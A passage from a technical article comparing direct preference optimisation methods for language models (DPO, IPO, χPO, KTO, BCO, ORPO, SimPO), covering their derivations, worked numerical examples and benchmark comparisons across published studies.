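| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the standard setting for DPO, and the 0.7-point difference there is well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage was large only when training ran longer or β was ten times smaller. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, while χPO's kept improving and then levelled off.

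These results match the theory, but they are mainly useful to someone who doesn't already have good DPO settings, because a method that tolerates poor settings takes less tuning. In that sense χPO is also simpler to use than DPO, and it requires almost no extra code. One task and one small model are not enough to show that this tolerance carries over to large chat models.

### Why neither method replaced DPO

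Developers have reported using DPO in models from Zephyr in 2023 to Olmo 3 in 2025, and there is no evidence among the models described earlier that IPO or χPO replaced it.

Researchers did notice both methods, though the examples here show influence on research rather than adoption. Lambert lists IPO first among the variants of DPO in his lecture and remarks that such variants are often a one-line change. A March 2026 list from Paper Digest, a website that ranks papers by influence, placed the IPO paper first among papers from the 2024 conference where it appeared. Theorists have also extended χPO. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes one more line to handle corrupted preference labels and protect labelers' privacy.

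χPO's late arrival could partly explain why it is less widely used than DPO. It appeared in July 2024, when DPO already had tested settings and many users. Timing is a weaker explanation for IPO, which was available as a preprint in 2023, when developers were still working out how to use DPO. Habit can also keep people from making a one-line change if they would have to tune β again.

Assumptions that users can't check are probably not the main obstacle to adopting χPO. DPO's assumptions are just as hard to verify, and developers used it with data that plainly violated them, so they had no special reason to be strict about χPO's.

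The lack of a visible gain is a better explanation. The IPO paper reported no language-model results, and χPO only matched DPO at the standard setting. The later finding that IPO over-optimises less came from summarization models, and developers could already reduce over-optimisation in other ways, including early stopping, which Azar and colleagues themselves mention. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, stopping DPO after half an epoch would have avoided most of its decline. A low learning rate also limits how far the policy moves in a fixed number of steps.

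However, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the quality of the policy's responses, so a developer who uses early stopping has to generate responses from several checkpoints and have someone judge them. Most teams evaluate their models anyway, so this is probably little extra work. But no experiment described here tests whether early stopping gives the same protection as χPO on a large chat model.

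Meta's choice for Llama 3 fits this account, since a large developer fixed problems it saw in DPO training without waiting for a guarantee. Meta stabilised DPO by adding a term that raises the probability of chosen responses. Huang and colleagues proved that a closely related loss does not achieve single-policy concentrability. Meta was not rejecting the stronger theorem, since it had little or no opportunity to consider χPO. The Llama 3 and χPO papers both came out in July 2024.

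IPO and χPO suggest that stronger guarantees alone are not enough to displace an equally simple method. Neither was introduced with results showing visibly better chat models, so these cases don't show whether developers would prefer a method with both stronger guarantees and better results.

The public record may also miss some users, because a laboratory can change one line of its training code without mentioning it, or may loosely call a modified loss "DPO". A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that these methods are unused than it would be for a method that needs a new network or training stage, which a laboratory would be more likely to describe.

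## KTO, ORPO and SimPO: removing paired data and the reference model

IPO and χPO kept DPO's data and networks but offered stronger guarantees about the result. Three methods published between February and May 2024 instead removed parts of DPO's training setup. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) replaces preference pairs with a label on each response, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes the reference model and a training stage, and simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes only the reference model. None came with a proof that it reaches the same optimum as RLHF, but if simplicity drives adoption, they should have spread without one.

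### KTO

Preference pairs are expensive because someone has to compare two responses to the same prompt. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response is cheaper, and companies can collect it from ordinary users. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduces a loss designed for these labels.

They based it on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀:

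v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at least z₀, and −λ · (z₀ − z)^α otherwise

In experiments with money, the median person had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. Because α is below 1, doubling a gain multiplies its perceived value by only about 1.84. λ measures loss aversion, so a loss feels 2.25 times as bad as an equal gain feels good.

In KTO, the outcome is r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β. Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the power function with σ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Like the original curve, σ flattens out for both large gains and large losses. The values are

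good response: λ_good · σ( β · (r − z₀) )

bad response: λ_bad · σ( β · (z₀ − r) )

Training maximises the average value, so it raises r for good responses and lowers it for bad ones. β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and in practice it affects drift from the reference model much as it does in DPO.

DPO scores a chosen response using the rejected response as the reference point. KTO may have no second response, so its reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which equals the average r of the responses the policy currently generates. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises a good response's r from 0 to 10. The response's value rises from 0.5 to 0.73 if z₀ stays at 0, but remains 0.5 if the policy has changed so much that z₀ has also risen to 10.

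Measuring this KL divergence properly would require sampling from the policy, the slow step that DPO removed. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased and defend it partly by saying that people's reference points are biased too. KTO also treats the reference point z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient. The reference point therefore affects only each example's weight, and the gradient does not directly push the KL divergence down.

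The weights λ_good and λ_bad, both 1 by default, mainly correct for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. With one good response for every ten bad ones, the researchers recommend setting λ_good between 10 and 15 and leaving λ_bad at 1, so that the good responses together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the bad responses more total weight.

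KTO needs simpler data than DPO, but it keeps the reference model and adds a pass through the networks to estimate z₀. Developers also have to retune, since the best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* compares KTO with DPO on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into a good and a bad example for KTO. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size, as judged by GPT-4. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on the Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models trained without it tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

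These examples still came from pairs, so the researchers also used KTO to train Mistral 7B on one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 percent. KTO's responses beat the dataset's own target responses 63 percent of the time, against 60 percent for DPO trained on all the pairs. The error margins overlap, so KTO at least matched DPO. In another test, KTO outperformed DPO on Llama 7B after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the good responses.

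### Which part of prospect theory KTO needs

Ethayarajh and colleagues changed parts of the loss one at a time and trained Zephyr's supervised fine-tuned model on UltraFeedback with each version. The table gives the results for two of their tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
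| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| log σ in place of σ | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| Straight line in place of σ | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Bad responses count twice as much as good ones | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0% | 46.3% |

KTO depends most on the S-shaped curve. The reference point also seems to help, but the evidence for this is weaker. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 problems, and a four-point difference on a test that small could be due to chance.

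Adding loss aversion to KTO did not help. The tested setting closest to Kahneman and Tversky's estimate of 2.25 counted bad responses twice as much as good ones, and it lowered both scores. KTO's default weights gains and losses equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues also write that people almost certainly don't judge text by the value function they use for money. The theory led the researchers to a useful curve, but the results don't suggest that the curve works because it describes human judgment.

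The KTO paper's analysis contains an explanation that requires no psychology. An example's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), where u = β · (r − z₀). This is 0.25 when u is 0 and less than 0.01 when u is 5 or −5. KTO therefore nearly ignores a supposedly good response to which the policy assigns a very low probability, whereas DPO gives a weight of 0.99 to a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by the same amount. Ignoring such examples helps if many of them are mislabelled, but KTO may underfit if they are correct and hard to learn.

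The KTO paper also has a theorem about contradictory labels. Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer A to B, β is 1, and the reference model writes A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. DPO's optimal policy then writes B 73 percent of the time, although most labelers prefer A. By the theorem, a KTO update with equal weights makes A more likely relative to B. But DPO also raises A's probability, from 20 to 27 percent, and stops there because of the KL penalty. The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO update, so it is weak support for the claim that KTO has better worst-case guarantees.

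### Binary classifier optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found a more direct connection between single labels and DPO. Their method, BCO, trains the policy as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones, with DPO's implicit reward r̂ as the classifier's score. For one good and one bad response, the loss is

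−log σ( r̂(good) − δ ) − log σ( δ − r̂(bad) )

They proved that this is always larger than DPO's loss on the same two responses. The proof takes one line of algebra. For any numbers a and b,

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b)) > 1 + e^(−(a+b))

If we set a to r̂(good) − δ and b to δ − r̂(bad), then take logarithms, the left side becomes BCO's loss and the right side becomes DPO's. BCO's loss is therefore an upper bound on DPO's, and reducing it lowers that bound, although the two losses may have different minima.

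The bound can be loose, and δ is meant to tighten it. If the good response has an implicit reward of 5 and the bad one 3, DPO's loss is 0.13. BCO's loss is 3.06 with δ at 0 but 0.63 with δ at 4, halfway between the rewards. During training, BCO sets δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of the good and the bad responses.

The proof also assumes that good and bad responses come from the same prompts. Real feedback often violates this. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its good labels will come from writing prompts and most of its bad ones from coding prompts. The proof's assumption led Jung and colleagues to this problem and to a way to reduce it. They train a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to come with a good label, then reweight the bad examples accordingly.

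KTO and BCO have similar losses from very different derivations. Both compare one response's implicit reward with a reference point, but BCO uses log σ where KTO uses σ. Making that change in KTO lowered its GSM8K score by 11 points. Yet on Anthropic's dialogue data, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning only about half as much as DPO did. On the same data, BCO's loss with the shift δ outperformed DPO for one of the two models they tested. The GSM8K and dialogue experiments used different models and tests, so they don't establish whether σ or log σ is better in general.

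According to Lambert, Nvidia combined the BCO loss with DPO for Nemotron 3. DPO needs paired data, so Nvidia must have had some, and a shortage of pairs probably isn't why it added BCO.

### ORPO

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good responses but doesn't directly penalise bad ones. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) showed this by fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue data. The rejected responses became more likely too, and sometimes more likely than the chosen ones. The paper concluded that a mild penalty on rejected responses during supervised fine-tuning could replace the separate preference stage.

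ORPO first computes the typical probability of a token in the response:

P(y|x) = e^( log π(y|x) / length(y) )

The odds of a response are P / (1 − P), and the loss is

−log P(chosen|x) − λ · log σ( log odds(chosen|x) − log odds(rejected|x) )

The first term of ORPO's loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second, weighted by λ, raises the odds of the chosen response relative to those of the rejected one. In the main experiments, λ was between 0.1 and 0.25.

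Hong and colleagues used odds because a plain ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model that is still learning the task. Suppose P is 0.6 for the chosen response and the aim is a difference of 2 between the logarithms for the two responses. P for the rejected response then has to fall to 0.17 with odds, but to 0.08 with plain probabilities.

Averaging over tokens is essential here. Without it, a response of 40 tokens might have a probability of e^(−40), and 1 minus that is practically 1, so the odds would be almost equal to the probability. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares many variants of DPO, also notes that ORPO corrects for length by averaging.

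The ORPO paper justifies its use of odds by analysing the gradient, but it gets part of the explanation backwards. The gradient contains the factor 1 / (1 − P), where P is the probability the model assigns to a response. The paper says this factor amplifies updates when P is low, but it actually grows with P, from 1.1 when P is 0.1 to 10 when P is 0.9. The mistake did not affect training, because the software computes the gradient from the loss. This shows that a method can work without a correct explanation of why it works.

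ORPO removes the reference model and the separate supervised fine-tuning stage. It needs two forward passes per preference pair, while DPO needs four unless developers compute the reference model's outputs in advance.

The most useful comparison is with Zephyr, which had the same base model but went through supervised fine-tuning before DPO. ORPO came close to Zephyr's results with one fewer training stage. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone scored 87.9 percent on AlpacaEval, against Zephyr's 90.6, and a cleaned version of the data raised ORPO's score to 91.4. On MT-Bench, the model trained on the cleaned data scored 7.32 and Zephyr 7.34.

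Some of the paper's larger margins are less convincing. Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 scored 71.8 percent on AlpacaEval with ORPO and 50.6 percent with DPO. The paper's DPO version of Llama 2 produced output that could not be evaluated. The Tülu 2 team had already trained Llama 2 successfully with DPO, so this baseline was probably badly tuned.

Among small models, ORPO did better against DPO as model size increased. On Anthropic's data, a reward model scored ORPO's responses above DPO's 42 percent of the time at 125 million parameters and 71 percent at 1.3 billion. Hong and colleagues did not test models above seven billion parameters. The SimPO paper later found that ORPO gave better results when it started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. ORPO does not require this extra stage, but developers who want the best model may keep it.

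### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used the same score as RRHF, the average log-probability per token, and put it into a loss like DPO's:

−log σ( β · log π(chosen|x) / length(chosen) − β · log π(rejected|x) / length(rejected) − γ )

γ is a target margin. The loss keeps pushing noticeably until the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's by more than γ. The researchers borrowed this idea from classification, where a larger margin often helps a model handle new examples. Here a larger γ made the policy rank held-out pairs more accurately, but beyond some point its responses got worse.

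The main argument for SimPO was that DPO trains an implicit reward that compares the policy with the reference model, although the policy alone generates responses. After DPO training, the policy gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes this disagreement as frequent.

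Under the RLHF objective, such a disagreement is not necessarily a fault. In the earlier example with three responses, C has a higher reward than A, but the reference model generates A more often. If β is 2, the best policy generates A 49 percent of the time and C 33 percent, because the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. SimPO's score also matches generation only approximately, because a model that samples token by token generates each response according to its total probability, without calculating the average.

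SimPO nevertheless did well in the original experiments. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B from two starting points each and tuned every method separately. Across the four settings, SimPO scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and 1.2 to 7.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions. But on GSM8K, SimPO lowered one Mistral model's score from 40.5 to 35.3 percent, while DPO lowered it only to 40.3.

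The strongest model started from Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 51.1 to 72.4 percent, well above GPT-4 Turbo's 55.0. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, it moved from 36th to 25th place, the highest rank among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The model did improve, but probably by less than its AlpacaEval score suggests.

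Dropping the reference model reduced running time by about 20 percent and peak memory by about 10 percent. Meng and colleagues note that DPO can match the memory saving if developers run the reference model separately, though this was not standard practice. But SimPO requires developers to tune γ, whose best value ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four settings.

SimPO has no KL penalty either. The policy still stayed fairly close to its starting point, which the researchers attribute to low learning rates, varied data and language models' general robustness. They admit that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its responses degenerate, and that SimPO needs a more rigorous theoretical analysis.

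### One pair under DPO and SimPO

Dividing by length can reverse the order of two responses, for example when the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 10.

| Quantity | Chosen | Rejected | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −9 | |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −44 | −11 | |
| DPO score, β = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Chosen |
| SimPO score, β = 2 | −2.0 | −1.8 | Rejected |
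| Log-ratio per token | 0.1 | 0.2 | Rejected |

DPO already ranks the pair correctly and gives it a weight of 0.45 in the gradient. SimPO ranks the pair wrongly and, with γ set to 1, gives it a weight of 0.77, so SimPO pushes harder to make each token of the chosen response more likely.

The last row keeps the reference model but divides by length. Training has raised the chosen response's total log-probability by 4 and the rejected one's by only 2, but the chosen response has four times as many tokens, so the rejected response has gained more per token. A model trained with DPO can thus appear to have learned a preference when training has only made each token of a long response slightly more likely.

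### What developers kept

Length-normalised DPO uses the per-token log-ratio as its score:

−log σ( β · log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) / length(chosen) − β · log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) / length(rejected) )

The Allen Institute for AI used length-normalised DPO for Tülu 3 in 2024. According to Lambert, Liquid AI also used a length-normalised version of DPO for LFM2. Both developers divided by length, as in SimPO, but kept the reference model.

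| Method | Labels | Reference model | Divides by length | Proven relation to RLHF or DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | No | Same optimum as RLHF, under assumptions |
| KTO | Good or bad | Yes | No | No proof of a shared optimum |
| BCO | Good or bad | Yes | No | Upper bound on DPO's loss |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Yes | None |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Yes | None |
| Length-normalised DPO | Pairs | Yes | Yes | DPO's proof no longer applies |

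DPO's proof fails for the length-normalised version because dividing by length amounts to using a different β for each response. The two log Z(x) terms then have different multipliers, so they cancel only when the responses are equally long. Developers accepted losing the proof to fix a practical problem, as Meta did when it modified DPO's loss for Llama 3.

None of Lambert's four examples from 2025 used KTO, ORPO or SimPO. This is only weak evidence that these methods spread less, since he was listing uses of DPO and would have had no reason to include a model trained only with KTO. The models that Hong, Meng and their colleagues released don't count as adoption, because the methods' inventors trained them.

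If these methods did spread less, one reason may be that most of them save less. Switching from PPO to DPO removes two networks and all the sampling during training, whereas switching from DPO to SimPO removes only one pass through a frozen network, which developers can already run once and store the results. KTO saves more, but only for developers who have single labels and can't make pairs cheaply. Many open projects could, because they used language models to write and grade the responses.

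### Whether dropping the reference model counts against the theory

SimPO outperformed DPO on the chat tests without aiming at the optimum of the RLHF objective. This result doesn't contradict DPO's theorem about that optimum, but it is evidence against the stronger belief that a policy has to approach the optimum to be a good chat model.

Deleting the reference model alone made the results worse. Without it, DPO's loss is the same as if the reference model assigned every response the same probability. Meng and colleagues tested nearly this loss by removing the division by length from SimPO while keeping the margin. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 11.9 percent with one Mistral model and 19.1 with the other, against 15.1 and 26.8 for DPO. The responses became long and repetitive. Removing the margin instead lowered SimPO's scores much less, to 16.8 and 30.9.

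The reference model was therefore useful, partly because it corrected for length. Meng and colleagues measured how closely a response's average log-probability rose with its length. The correlation was 0.82 with neither length normalization nor a reference model, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's derivation introduces the reference model to limit drift, not to correct for length. SimPO could drop the reference model because it corrected for length more directly.

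In a second test, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference model from KTO and retuned the weight on good responses. The score fell from 53.5 to 47.5 percent on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 51.6 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. They describe this version as usable when memory is limited but worse than standard KTO.

The theory thus supplied a helpful term, even though part of the benefit came from an effect outside the proof. Tülu 3 and LFM2 are consistent with this interpretation, since their developers added the length correction but kept the reference model. Chat tests also provide little evidence about the drift that the KL penalty was meant to limit. Meng and colleagues trained mainly on helpfulness data and say that SimPO does not explicitly address safety or honesty, so their results don't show that developers can safely drop the reference model where rare failures do serious harm.

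## Whether the derivations of IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO predicted their rankings

The papers that introduced IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO each gave reasons to expect an improvement on DPO. All but the IPO paper also reported language-model results in which the new method often matched or beat DPO, but each method's inventors chose the models, data and settings. Other researchers have since compared the methods under shared conditions, so we can check whether those reasons correctly predicted which methods would perform best.

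Most of the derivations don't imply an overall ranking. They imply an advantage under particular conditions.

| Method | What its derivation or rationale implies | Where the advantage should appear |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | The policy stays closer to the reference model and over-optimises less than with DPO | Near-unanimous preferences, few labels per pair, long training |
| KTO | Single labels work about as well as pairs, and wrong labels do less harm | Unpaired, unbalanced or noisy feedback |
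| SimPO | Responses improve because the training score is closer to the probabilities that govern generation | Chat tests, provided the policy doesn't drift far |
| ORPO | One training stage does the work of two | Training that starts without supervised fine-tuning |

Only SimPO's rationale implies a higher score than DPO's on an ordinary chat benchmark. IPO and KTO could tie with DPO on clean, paired data without contradicting their derivations, and ORPO's main claimed advantage is that it needs one fewer training stage.

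Hugging Face published an early comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO in January 2024. After its engineers fixed a bug in their IPO code, IPO and DPO performed about equally well on paired data, and both beat KTO. Later comparisons covered more methods, with more thorough tuning.

### Eight methods with tuned settings

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods using the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training on fixed pairs. For most methods, it tests at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 days of processor time.

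The eight methods include DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO but not KTO. To fit ORPO to the shared procedure, the researchers removed the supervised fine-tuning term from its loss, since that training now came first, and added a β that scales the log odds. The table gives each method's score, in percent, with its best settings. The maths columns are averages over six tests.

| Method | Type of loss | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
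|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, modified | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
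| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. SimPO and ORPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, but each score has a margin of error of nearly two points. Every method improved on supervised fine-tuning by far more than it differed from DPO.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest pattern in these results concerns whether a method's loss is pairwise or pointwise, a distinction that gets little attention in the four rationales. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down.

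A pointwise loss, such as BCO's with δ held fixed, can fall when both responses' scores shift by the same amount, even though the gap between them stays the same. DPO's loss depends only on that gap, so the shift doesn't change it. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of the network's capacity on such shifts, leaving less for pairs that are hard to rank.

On Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight methods rank highest. The pairwise methods also took the top four places with Mistral 7B, and on maths with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

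Whole methods differ in several ways, so comparisons that change only the type of loss are more convincing. ORPO and ASFT both use log odds as their score, and ORPO reached 20.9 on Arena-Hard against ASFT's 13.5. The researchers also took two scores from other papers and tested each in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise version did better on maths in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

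The effect doesn't appear everywhere. The best method on Reddit summaries was pointwise, and the 3-billion-parameter model's chat results were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that the type of loss matters only for tasks of intermediate difficulty. On easy tasks, they argue, a pointwise method has more capacity than it needs, and on very hard tasks neither kind of method can learn the difficult pairs. They support this with an artificial experiment on tiny networks, but without an independent measure of difficulty it is hard to predict which tasks should show a gap.

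DPO's log-ratio score comes from the RLHF objective and ORPO's log-odds score does not, but this gave DPO no visible advantage. The two methods nearly tied on maths, and ORPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard.

DPO's derivation leads to a pairwise loss, but the losses for ordinary reward models, SLiC-HF and RRHF are pairwise too. A researcher could therefore have correctly chosen a pairwise loss without DPO's theorem.

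### Twenty losses with one set of defaults

Few developers can tune eight methods for months. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested DPO and 19 alternatives without tuning each one. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times with each loss, using preference pairs built from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and measured accuracy on the test problems.

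DPO averaged 49.8 percent. ORPO had the highest average at 53.9, followed by IPO at 52.4 and KTO at 50.5, while SimPO was last at 38.2. Because 19 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, Li required a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 was above that threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

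This doesn't show that the other losses are equivalent, because the experiment could have missed differences that a developer would care about. Li states that the design had an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference, but that can't be right, since ORPO's 4.1-point lead did not pass the threshold.

The five runs may not have been independent either. Li's software did not pass the random seed to the component that orders the training data, so runs that should have differed could be exact copies. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with the same training loss value. Identical models should give identical answers, because the tests always took the most probable next token, yet Li reports some variation in accuracy for every loss, and it is unclear why.

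Li fixed the fault and repeated the comparison for five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with three runs each. Supervised fine-tuning scored highest, at 54.4 percent, and SimPO was still last. The repeated comparison confirms that SimPO scores low with Li's settings, but does not show that those settings were suitable.

### Whether the settings were fair to SimPO

Li used a β of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, and set SimPO's margin γ to 0.5. The same β has very different effects in DPO and SimPO, because DPO multiplies it by a total over the whole response, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods, the best β for SimPO was between 10 and 400 times the best for DPO. In their experiment closest to Li's, on maths with Qwen models, SimPO's best β was 20.

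The margin, γ, makes the problem worse. SimPO's inventors recommend setting γ to about half of β, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues, but Li's γ was five times β. The preprint says the 20 losses used their published defaults, but SimPO did not. The margin affects the weight the loss gives each pair, which is σ(γ − β · lead), where the lead is the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's.

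| Settings | Weight at a lead of 0 | Weight at a lead of 1 | Lead at which the margin is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 (Li) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 5 |

With Li's settings, the chosen response's tokens have to become, on average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected one's to meet the margin. Until then, almost every pair gets the same weight, including pairs the policy already ranks well. This is close to the unweighted rule that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat one word, and SimPO has no reference model to limit the damage.

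SimPO's result at 1.5 billion parameters is weak evidence against the method. With tuned settings, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SimPO solved 78.9 percent of GSM8K problems, up from 66.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning alone. AlphaPO, which also uses no reference model, came second to last in Li's experiment but performed close to the other pairwise methods once Gorbatovski and colleagues had tuned it.

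### Rankings that changed with model size

SimPO went from last to first when Li moved to a seven-billion-parameter model and kept the same β and γ. The first two columns of results below count an answer only if it has the required format. The last column also accepts correct answers in other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict format | 7B, strict format | 7B, flexible format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
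| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's first place depends on the strict format rule. With flexible matching, it drops to fourth of five and DPO leads. Li attributes the reversal mainly to formatting, and argues that training without a reference model helps a larger model learn the format. Oddly, SimPO scored higher under the stricter rule, possibly because its responses continued past the formatted answer and the flexible rule picked up a later number.

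Li also trained the larger model differently, updating all the weights of the smaller models but only a small set of add-on weights at seven billion parameters, a technique called LoRA. To see whether this caused the reversal, Li tried both methods at three billion parameters and found little difference, with SimPO scoring 6.9 percent either way. But most answers at that size failed on format alone, since the untrained model scored 10.7 percent under the strict rule and 62.9 percent under the flexible one. Li did not train all the weights at seven billion parameters, so LoRA may still have mattered there. The corrected seeding also came too late for the 7-billion-parameter models, so each of their scores rests on effectively a single run.

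Differences between methods also shrank on tests further from the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K scores ranged over 19.3 points, from SimPO to an online reinforcement learning method that scored 58.0. Without those two, the range was about five points. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, all five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, a gap that chance could produce on a test of 5,000 problems. None of the models had trained on MATH, so the result mostly shows that brief training on school problems does little for competition problems, whichever loss is used.

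### Other starting points and a larger sweep

The ranking can depend on the starting model, even with the same data and tests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods, each trained from four starting models, following the SimPO paper's experimental setup. The table shows six of the methods, with scores averaged over six tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. Developers had already trained the two instruct models to follow instructions.

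| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |

ORPO ranked first of the nine methods on one Mistral model and last on the other. According to the survey's text, ORPO has the highest average on both base models, but the survey's table shows it fourth on Llama 3 8B, behind SLiC-HF, KTO and SimPO. SLiC-HF did best there, even though it isn't derived from the RLHF objective. On the two instruct models, all six methods lowered the average.

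Much of ORPO's lead on Mistral 7B came from one test of following precise instructions, where it scored 28.4 and the next best method scored 12.9. Without that test, ORPO's lead over KTO in average score falls from 3.0 points to 0.4, so a developer who read only the averages could overestimate how widely the advantage applies.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study done at Google. Li describes it as covering 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs at a single model size, so it can't show whether the ranking changes as models grow.

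### A loss found without a derivation

If the exact formula matters so little, a search might find a good one without any theory. Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, tried this by asking a language model to write new losses as code. They trained a model with each loss, tested it, gave the scores back to the language model and asked for more losses.

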